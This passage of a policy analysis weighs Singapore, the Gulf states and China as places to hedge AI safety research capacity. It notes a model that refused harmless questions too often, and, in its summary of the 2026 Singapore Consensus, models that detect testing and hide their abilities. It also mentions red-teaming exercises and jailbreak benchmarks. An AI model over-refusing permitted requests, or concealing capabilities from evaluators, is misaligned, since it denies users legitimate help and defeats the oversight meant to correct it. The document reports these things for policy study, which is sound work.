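Elected governments can also change policy abruptly. In South Korea, Yoon's government cut the state research budget for 2024 by about 15% halfway through its term, after he had complained of vested interests in research funding. The research community had no more warning than Ant's investors did, and laboratories lost money for projects already under way. Later budgets restored the funding.

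Japan's institute dates from February 2024, when Fumio Kishida was prime minister. It kept its name and work when Shigeru Ishiba replaced him that October and when Sanae Takaichi took over a year later, and Takaichi's government planned to enlarge it. But all three leaders came from the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for nearly the whole time since 1955. Japan's case, much like Singapore's, therefore shows only what happens when the leader changes within one party. Of the three countries, only South Korea has had the opposition take over. Both institutes are also under three years old.

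### Steadiness and independence

States without competitive elections should not be rated as steadier in general. The evidence suggests that their policy is less steady on average, and China and Saudi Arabia have made sudden reversals that no court or legislature could slow. Singapore is the exception, with a record about as steady as Japan's and steadier than the recent American one. Its steadiness comes more from a stable ruling party and a habit of honouring contracts than from a weak opposition, so the same cannot be expected of the Gulf states or China.

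The candidate states do better on independence from Western elections, which is a separate matter. Xi's crackdown and the end of zero-Covid had domestic causes. But the South Korean crisis did too, and Japan changes prime ministers on its own schedule, so a state can hold real elections and still be out of step with American politics. Ideas and commercial pressure still spread between democracies, as Kraus described, and the South Korean and Japanese AI laws both make promoting the industry a main aim. Even so, neither country followed Britain and the United States in dropping "safety" from its institute's name.

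States without competitive elections still react to Western governments, so a backup there is exposed to Western elections. The Saudi recall was a response to the Canadian government, and a new American administration that insulted a Gulf ruler could cause a hedger to lose both the home centre and the backup in the same year. Nearly every candidate state also depends on American chips and models, which ties it further to American policy.

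If Singapore and Japan each had a 0.2 chance of losing their capacity, and a correlation of 0.1 with losses at home, each would keep its capacity in 72% of the cases where capacity at home was lost. There is little political evidence for giving the two countries different figures. The chance of loss should be higher for China and the Gulf states, and the 0.3 in the earlier example is not obviously too high.

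## What does Singapore offer?

Singapore's steady policies make it a useful hedge only if the country has safety work worth protecting. It has a national AI safety institute, and in 2025 and 2026 it hosted meetings at which Chinese and American researchers agreed on research priorities. It also has public research funding and a small independent safety community. But no Singaporean company builds frontier models, so testers there can examine only what foreign developers release or choose to show them.

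### The institute and its tests

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, set up the country's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024. It gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre leads the technical work.

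The centre runs on a grant of S$50 million, about US$39 million, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The grant began in October 2022, before the institute existed, and pays for more than AI safety. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre also helps businesses try out data-sharing tools and aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust. The page lists no headcount or separate budget for the institute. The institute's budget is certainly far smaller than that of the British institute, which received £120 million in a single autumn budget.

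Much of the testing concerns language. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, and a tester who works only in English will miss the failure. The institute worked with its Japanese counterpart to translate local safety benchmarks. It worked with its Canadian counterpart to check whether "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' answers, grade consistently across languages. If a judge is unreliable in Thai, for example, its Thai safety scores mean little, even if the questions are good. The institute also contributes to joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the group of national testing bodies, using Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing software.

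The institute's other main subject is AI agents. With the South Korean institute, it tested whether agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary office work. The two institutes wrote 12 realistic multi-step tasks in areas such as customer service and enterprise productivity, and looked at both the result and how the agent had handled the data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that agents could finish a task correctly and still mishandle data. For instance, an agent might settle a refund properly but include another customer's address in its reply. A test that checked only the refund would not detect this. The 12 tasks show that this failure happens, but they are too few to show how often it would happen in everyday use.

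The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* describes a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix it. Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to extract private data from generative AI apps, in English and in regional languages. The apps protected data inconsistently, and their safeguards were inadequate across languages. Few institutes elsewhere could easily recruit such a range of native speakers. But the participants tested finished apps, where a leak may come from the developer's setup, so the results are weaker evidence about the underlying frontier models.

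The institute also studies social effects, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Its published list of work does not include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyber-attack or escape human control. The British institute specialises in these tests, and a hedger who wanted to be able to run them in Singapore too would have to build most of that capacity from scratch. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore deals with AI-enabled hacking, but when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, the agency responded with an advisory telling firms to patch their systems.

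### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to AI safety is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met to agree on which technical safety problems most needed research. The participants came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The consensus was written by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Tsinghua University academics, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. It sorts the research into methods for assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use, and is presented as a "living document" that others can still comment on.

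A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries and led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for Chinese organisations, four for American ones, three for Singaporean ones and two for Mila, the Canadian institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The Chinese members include the head of the Shanghai AI Lab and the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that also helped run the secretariat. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed, as did staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group.

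The list of government contributors is less balanced. It includes people from the British, South Korean and Japanese institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry, and two from a research academy under China's industry ministry, but nobody from the US government. All of them contributed in a personal capacity, so the document does not commit their employers or governments to anything.

The Singapore Consensus draws on existing research agendas, chiefly the International AI Safety Report that Bengio chairs, and was revised over several rounds of comments. This method tends to keep whatever nobody strongly objects to. It works for technical questions, which is partly why the document leaves out policy research. The Consensus argues that rivals can cooperate on safety research that gives the other side little advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing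 for orders. The 2026 edition includes some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations in these "areas of mutual interest".

The 2026 edition does not rank its priorities from first to last, but it singles out three as critical because of the past year's developments:

- Preventing misuse and limiting its damage, above all in cyber-attacks and sexual abuse imagery. Biological and chemical misuse also falls under this heading, since models now beat PhD-level experts on some tests and users can consistently get round the safeguards.
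- Making open-weight models safer. The document puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability measured, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.
- Testing and controlling models that resist oversight. Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may hide what they can do, and developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision itself hard for people to check.

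For the third priority, the document recommends research on keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable to monitors, and secure access for outside testers. It also proposes hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Governments that distrust each other would need such hardware before they could rely on any agreement.

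The 2025 edition had three parts, and the new one adds a fourth, on "societal resilience", because misuse and malfunctions had multiplied. It covers preparing hospitals, software suppliers and others for failures that prevention does not stop. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles and compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach them. The principles include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, and interruptibility, which means making sure that someone can stop it.

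The Consensus gives Singapore influence over what others study, but it funds no research and is easier to move than a laboratory. Singapore also offers a place that both Chinese and American researchers will visit, which London and Washington may find harder to provide. A hedger can't store that as spare capacity, but a second country could still host such meetings if a political shock left the home country unable to.

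### Public money and independent groups

In January 2026 Singapore's government said it would put more than S$1 billion, about US$779 million, into public AI research through 2030. According to Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026), the priorities include "responsible AI" and systems that use fewer resources, and the money will also go to training researchers and helping industries adopt AI. The government did not say how much would go to safety. "Responsible AI" usually includes fairness and explainability as well as the risks that most concern the AI safety field, so not all of the money allocated to it would count as safety funding.

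S$1 billion over five years is S$200 million a year. As a rough guide, if a twentieth of that went to safety research, it would be S$10 million a year, or about US$8 million. That is a little less than the American centre's annual budget and would support a few dozen researchers. The real share could be several times higher or close to zero.

Outside government, the main group is the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which supports people working on AI safety in the city. Three of its staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus, as did Clement Neo of Neo Research, which the document lists with the hub. Companies that test AI systems for clients, such as Resaro and AIDX Tech, also took part, along with a dozen academics from four Singaporean universities. The academics are probably the most durable part of this community, because their salaries don't depend on a foreign donor. A hub or a small research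 group usually depends on grants, mostly from American or British funders, so it would need several years' funding in advance to serve as a hedge. Singapore's universities and Asian workforce still make it a good place for a hub that recruits people who cannot move to London or San Francisco.

### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* lists joint research on agents and evaluation methods, with attention to languages, and exchanges of research findings. They will also write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models* describes the aim as finding "ways to access" such models for testing.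 The plan for a white paper suggests that Singapore's government does not yet have early access. Microsoft is also an odd partner for getting access, since it sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service but is not itself a leading developer. It has similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

Anthropic's memorandum, signed on 13 October, covers model evaluation, incident response and the responsible adoption of AI. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, told a press conference the next day that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, although a remark by Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, sounds like a description of pre-release access. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* quotes Mann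 on the value of working with safety institutes to understand new models "as they're being developed". Sellitto added that any organisation could apply to the company's programme for verified cyber-security users.

Neither agreement, then, gives Singapore the kind of pre-release access the British institute had when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's main investors, but that large stake did not help Singapore get such access either. The government also wants faster warnings. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, had just asked AI companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to the company.

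Anthropic opened its Singapore office on 14 October, but its 12 advertised jobs were in areas such as sales, marketing and finance. Its regional manager said the focus was on "go-to-market". The office may make access easier to negotiate later, but it has not brought safety researchers to the city. It has deepened Singapore's reliance on American models, since more than 1,500 of the government's technology staff use Anthropic's coding tool.

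### The September declaration and the proposed treaty

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a statement on frontier AI signed by 22 leaders. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed for Singapore, and the foreign ministers of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain also signed. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

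The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes the statement as a call for "binding" government oversight. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is weaker and does not use that word. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. It does not specify who would enforce the testing.

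Singapore went further five days later, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention, such as the UN's 1992 climate treaty, sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later negotiation. He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union does for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear verification. He named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of rogue actors, and economic, social and political upheaval. He thought it "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

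According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan proposed starting with scientific cooperation, since governments could compare testing methods and report serious incidents quickly even while they disagreed about rules. This fits what Singapore already does through the Consensus and its joint tests. Without common rules, larger powers decide for small states, so Singapore has a reason to keep supporting safety work whoever governs in Washington. However, framework conventions take years to negotiate, and no treaty could make up for the current lack of access to models.

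Singapore did not sign the next declaration, which Britain, France, Japan and six other states signed in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes a promise to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to build a public repository of test methods and results. Singapore's absence is weak evidence of a change of mind, because Germany and Australia also backed the September call and did not sign in Paris. If the signatories build the repository, Singapore's testers can use it anyway.

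### If London and Washington stopped sharing

If the British and American institutes ended all cooperation with Singapore, most of the Singapore institute's current work would continue. Its own government funds it, its staff work at a local university and a local agency, and Moonshot belongs to Singapore. It could keep using its copy of Inspect, the British testing software, because the code is open, though it would lose the help of the people who wrote it. Japan, South Korea and Canada, its partners in the joint tests it describes, could keep working with it. The Consensus would lose one British official and no American ones. Singapore has no pre-release access from Anthropic, so that would not change.

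The institute would lose the chance to learn how to test AI models for the most dangerous abilities. Specialists in biological weapons or advanced hacking pass on much of their knowledge in person, and some of it is secret. Without access to the British institute, Singapore would have to train its own specialists or hire them from abroad.

A break with the American companies would do more damage than a break with the two institutes. If Washington again barred foreigners from the newest American models, Singapore's testers would have to work on older or open-weight models, many of them Chinese. They could still use these to study agents, languages and the removal of safeguards.

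Singapore's present work would therefore survive a shock in London or Washington largely because it depends so little on either. If a hedger paid to add a British-style unit for testing unreleased models, the correlation between losses in Singapore and losses at home would rise. If dependence on American access raised it from the last section's 0.1 to 0.5, Singapore's capacity would survive in only 40% of the cases where capacity at home was lost, down from 72%. That is no better than the closely tied democracy in the earlier example.

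A hedger could avoid much of this by funding work that needs no company's permission. Research on open-weight models is the obvious candidate, because the 2026 Consensus treats it as critical and testers can run the models on their own machines. Singapore would still need American chips or cloud services, but it could buy chips in advance, which it cannot do with access to future models. A centre doing this work would find some dangers late, but it could still warn governments about open models, which their developers cannot recall.

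## What do the Gulf states offer?

The Gulf states have spent heavily on data centres, chips and their own AI models, but far less on studying how advanced AI could go wrong. Singapore, by contrast, has no frontier AI developer but does a fair amount of safety work.

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which should eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. It is led by G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Its first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported that the emirate also agreed in November to use OpenAI's models to help officials check permits and food imports against its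 regulations.

A safety group of a few dozen researchers needs only a small fraction of the computing power on a campus this size, and could rent that much in many other countries. The campus's scale therefore adds little to the case for a hedge. It matters more who in the Gulf studies AI safety and what they study.

### Safety work in the UAE

The main research body is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The government pays every student's fees and owns the intellectual property that staff and students develop on campus, according to Semafor's *Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president says* (2026). Its Institute of Foundation Models has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Sunnyvale, California, and builds large models, including the K2 family and Jais, an Arabic model. When the Sunnyvale laboratory opened, MBZUAI (2025) said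 the institute had a team dedicated to safety systems.

The institute publishes its finished model along with the training code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Safety researchers can use these to trace when an unwanted behavior first appeared, which they cannot do with a closed model. Anyone who has downloaded the material keeps it, whatever later happens in Abu Dhabi.

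MBZUAI's developers test their own models and publish the weaknesses they find. K2-Think, a reasoning system from September 2025, averaged 0.75 out of 1 on four safety tests. The paper *K2-Think* (2025) reports that the system resisted obvious attacks but was weak against indirect ones. Three months later, *K2-V2* (2025) reported that users could still trick the next model into breaking its rules. That model also refused too often, scoring 0.11 on Or-Bench, a set of harmless questions phrased to look dangerous.

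The newest model, released in November 2026, is much better than its predecessor at answering harmless questions but worse at resisting tricks and keeping information secret. *K2-Horizon* (2026) rates the two equal overall. In the developers' UAE-specific test, the new model refused 99.5% of harmful requests. It did better than two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which apparently lacked the regional knowledge to recognise some of the requests as harmful.

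Local knowledge of this kind is probably the most distinctive thing Gulf researchers could add to the field. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) calls the safety of Arabic models "largely unexplored". It tested seven models on 801 prompts written by hand in Modern Standard Arabic, using eight methods of attack. The best model reached a safety score of only 68%. Still, unlike the British institute's tests for the most dangerous abilities, these tests mostly measure what a model will refuse and how easily a user can get round the refusal.

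The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general of its parent body, the Advanced Technology Research Council, also advises the UAE's president. He said in Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) that TII is developing AgentGuard, a set of filters and "circuit breakers" meant to stop AI agents from doing things they should not. He conceded that it would not catch every failure and called it "better than nothing". Outsiders cannot judge it until TII releases it or publishes test results.

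Al Bannai also said that TII had competed at the frontier of language models before turning to smaller, specialised ones. Its largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, while the largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion. Small models are cheaper for companies to run, but building them gives a laboratory less first-hand experience of the abilities that most worry safety researchers.

G42 has gone further than TII in setting out how it would handle severe risks. Its safety framework sets thresholds for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and commits the company to extra safeguards or limits on release when a model nears one. G42 also said it would hold annual external reviews and publish a transparency report. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, advised on the text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*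 lists twelve developers with a published policy, including G42 but not TII. However, the framework is a company's promise about its own products and supports no independent research.

G42, Microsoft and MBZUAI also launched a Responsible AI Future Foundation in February 2025, whose research agenda includes safety methods, bias and explainability. Rose (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* that it would employ 15 MBZUAI research professors. If even five of them worked on severe risks, they would make a respectable group, though the foundation's funders all build or sell AI.

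### The institute that the UAE has not built

In July 2025 the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, a public policy school in Dubai, proposed a UAE AI safety institute. The school's *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) described a "critical gap" between the country's investment in AI and its role in making AI secure. The institute would research the security of advanced AI, develop ways of verifying claims about it, and work with other countries. The school thought the UAE was well placed because of its strength in cybersecurity, the scale of its state investment and its good relations with rival AI powers.

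The proposal also had the more immediate purpose of helping the UAE protect the American chips it was buying, as it had just promised Washington it would. An institute founded for that reason might prioritise the security of chips and model weights over the study of how models behave.

As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that the UAE government has acted on the proposal. On 25 November a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, represented the country at an AI safety summit in Barbados. *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), the state news agency WAM's account of her visit, covers the UAE's AI minister, its school curriculum, MBZUAI and the Falcon models. It does not mention a safety institute, which the government would probably have brought up if it had one.

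The closest substitute is the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which the UAE's Cyber Security Council announced in May 2026 with Cisco and Open Innovation AI. WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026) describes checks for data leaks, tampered model weights, risky use of tools by agents, and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text that a model reads). Systems that pass receive a national certification mark. According to Open Innovation AI (2026), the lab is running and aims to examine tens of thousands of agents a year for ministries, banks, hospitals and local developers.

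That is useful work, and Singapore's institute has tested some of the same failures. But the lab certifies products for use in the UAE, partly by checking them against Emirati policy, and the announcement does not commit it to publishing research. Its two corporate partners also sell the security software the lab runs on. A hedger could not easily turn it into a place that studies unreleased frontier models and publishes its findings.

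At a summit in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026, Al Bannai argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe. He called for independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, with closer scrutiny where AI makes decisions in hospitals or traffic. His interviewer, CNN's Becky Anderson, asked how checks and balances could work when one government is investor, regulator, customer and builder. He acknowledged the tension but rejected waiting for a perfect system. The same difficulty applies to his own council, which oversees TII, so by his argument someone else should certify Falcon and AgentGuard.

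He also told the audience that "nobody is going to slow down", so governments should prepare to test ever stronger models. Ten days earlier at the United Nations, Singapore's foreign minister had taken much the same view of a halt. His remarks indicate that an Emirati host would welcome a report that an agent leaks patient records, because it would help the government deploy AI with more confidence. The host would be less likely to welcome a report that a whole class of models was too dangerous to deploy, which would threaten the country's largest investments.

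### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's approach to AI also starts from industry. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and offers Arabic models. Microsoft planned to open a cloud region there in November 2026, and Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in the country by 2028. On safety, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, has published ethics principles that cover fairness, privacy and reliability. Riyadh also hosts an international centre for AI research and ethics under UNESCO's auspices. Both bodies could contribute to standards, but neither is known for testing frontier models. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, near Jeddah, has the strongest researchers and would be the more natural partner for technical work.

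Qatar's equivalent is the Qatar Computing Research Institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, which built the Arabic model Fanar. The institute has long experience with Arabic text and could help fill the gap that the ASAS tests exposed. A funder who wanted Arabic safety research as a hedge could support it in Doha, Abu Dhabi or near Jeddah, though all three were within range of the same war. The choice might depend on which team was willing to publish.

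### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. The next day, objects struck a UAE data centre belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). In all, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE directly in the first days of the war, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Some banks lost services. In April an attack disabled a second part of the Bahraini operation, and AWS's whole Bahrain region went offline.

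AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centres. A customer who spreads work over several zones expects it to keep running if any one fails. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report carried by the Times of Israel, quotes the company's admission that the damage spanned several zones and "exceeded" what its services could withstand. The zones protected customers against fires and power cuts, which usually strike one site at a time, but gave much less protection against an enemy aiming at all of them.

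In mid-September AWS said it could not restore access in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, and was still trying to recover services in the other two. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. It had exhausted every means of recovering data that Bahraini customers had not moved out before April, and it could not reach data held only in the Emirati zone it was unable to restore. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent in both countries. Most customers in Bahrain had moved in time, because AWS began urging them to leave after the first strike there.

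In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the branch of the armed forces that runs its missile programme, named 18 companies as its next targets, including American technology giants and G42. In April the armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed Stargate UAE, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In late October, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that Iran was creating a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". He warned the region's governments, funds and companies against giving money, land or energy to AI firms that aid attacks on Iran.

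The threats have already changed plans for the UAE's 5-gigawatt data centre campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, draws on six unnamed people. Four of them said the campus, originally a single 26-square-kilometre site, would probably become a network of data centres across the country. For the most sensitive data, officials were considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

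Most investors have stayed, although some have become more cautious. EnterpriseAM found that work continued on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects, despite higher insurance costs and supply delays after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. But *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had not yet signed a lease for the fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus it was expected to take. Fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States has flared up repeatedly since the spring, and there is no peace agreement. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement allied with Iran, have stepped up their attacks on Saudi Arabia and forced it to postpone its main investment conference.

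### Would a small institute have fared better?

Universities are the nearest comparison, and they came through the war much better than the data centres. Khaleej Times' *UAE universities to resume in-person classes* (2026) reports that they taught remotely from the outbreak of the war until 20 April, about seven weeks. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, told Semafor that no strikes had landed near the campus, that some students left for a few weeks before returning, and that daily work hardly had to change. He had an incentive to sound reassuring, but his account is plausible because AI research is largely done on remote computers.

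New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi moved foreign students into hotels and then helped them leave the country, and most came back only in May. One student flew ten and a half hours home to South Korea with her final exams unfinished (The National, *We've come out stronger*, 2026). Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi kept its dormitories open for about 150 students and put Wi-Fi in its basement shelter in case an attack trapped people there (Christou, *Universities in the UAE look to get back on track*, 2026).

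Unlike researchers, who can leave as those students did, a data centre has to stay where it is. It is also large, easy to find and useful to an enemy's armed forces, which an office of forty researchers need not be. An institute that stored its code and results abroad and rented computing power in more than one region could have kept working through March from hotels and relatives' houses. One that kept everything in a single Emirati zone might have lost years of work. MBZUAI already has laboratories in Paris and California to fall back on. A safety centre with similar laboratories abroad would be more resilient, but it would then rely partly on the democracies whose politics it was supposed to hedge against.

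An American name can also make an institution a target. Times Higher Education's *Iran attack threat prompts US universities to take precautions* (2026) reports that in late March the Revolutionary Guards declared American and Israeli universities in the region "legitimate targets" in retaliation for damage to two Iranian ones, and told people to stay at least a kilometre from their campuses. A Gulf branch of an American safety organisation might attract the same threat, and a local body with its own name would probably attract less attention. Local ownership doesn't guarantee safety, though, since G42 was on the list of companies.

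Even without hitting an institute, a war can drive its staff away. Safety specialists can find work elsewhere, so a second evacuation might persuade many of them not to return. A parent organisation may also close the institute before its staff leave. In February 2024, two years before this war, Texas A&M University's governing board cited regional instability when it voted to close its Qatar campus by 2028.

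A monarchy's steady succession protects against electoral turnover, but it did not prevent this war damage. The war was also linked to politics in the home jurisdiction, because it began with a decision in Washington. The American administration that had remade the country's AI safety centre took part in the attack that led Iran to launch drones at Abu Dhabi. A hedger therefore has to treat war both as another way to lose the Gulf centre and as a reason that loss is more likely to coincide with one at home.

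The earlier example put the chance of losing a centre in a Gulf state at 0.3, counting only political risk. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance, again an invented figure, that a war closes the centre for good within ten years, independent of the political risk. The total chance of loss becomes 0.37 (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). If the correlation with losses at home stays at 0.1, the centre survives in 53% of the cases where capacity at home is lost, down from 61%. If American decisions raise the correlation to 0.3, it survives in only 34%, which is worse than the 40% for a centre in the closely tied democracy.

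One in ten may be too high for a small institute, since the universities reopened within weeks. War is also a risk in some of the democracies a hedger might choose instead. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and South Korea's alliance with the United States could draw it into a conflict that Washington started. Singapore and the Netherlands have no hostile neighbour of that kind.

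## What does China offer?

China has companies that build models close to the American frontier, researchers who study how such models could go wrong, and a government that can order the companies to act. It is also the hardest of the candidates for a Western funder to work in. A foreign charity needs official permission under China's overseas NGO law to run a programme there, the state supervises every institution it might work with, and American law restricts dealings with some of them. A hedger can therefore place little capacity in China. But Chinese institutions already do safety work and pay for it themselves, and a change of government in Washington or London would not close them. Their work adds to global safety capacity without a hedger's money, though its value to other countries depends on how much of it is shared abroad.

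### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The international network of national AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, which had no national institute, although some Chinese experts attended individually. Three months later, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and described it as China's equivalent of these institutes.

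DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members of the association. Tsinghua and Peking are universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence build models as well as study them. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute do research, and the think tanks CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry. Tsinghua is the centre of the group, and the association's address and telephone number are there.

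Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that the association showed few signs of testing models or doing other work at home. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff. The association's website was only in English.

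Its authority is just as limited. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who speaks for the association in public, wrote that it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not find out which ministry backed it. Their later article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, had confirmed the backing. They do not describe the association as having any power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

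A loose network suited the government, which did not have to choose among the several bodies in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become the national institute. For a hedger, this means that a political shock, Chinese or foreign, would destroy little beyond a single point of contact for foreigners, since the association's members would carry on without it.

Analysts see obstacles on both the American and Chinese sides. The US government put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List in March 2025, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to deter people from talking. Members of Congress have also proposed restricting joint AI research with China. In China, Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed the association mostly to gain a part in international talks, and that economic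 growth comes first. The association's name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The companies' record lends some support to that reading. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments modelled on those that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. DeepSeek did not take part when the association organised a renewal in July 2025. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy everywhere.

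### Shanghai, Beijing and Concordia AI

The research happens both inside and around the member institutions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds much of the infrastructure for testing frontier models and Beijing works out which risks the tests should cover.

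The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest technically. It trains its own large models, the InternLM family, so its researchers can examine a model's internal workings and the copies saved during training, unlike testers who can only send prompts. It also runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks that lets researchers compare successive generations of models under the same conditions.

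In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of testing Chinese and foreign models against it. Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to dangers such as models deceiving their operators or helping someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, the British institute's software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the topics and methods closely matched those used in Britain and the United States. AI Frontiers called the work a significant step but judged the Chinese field far less mature than the American one.

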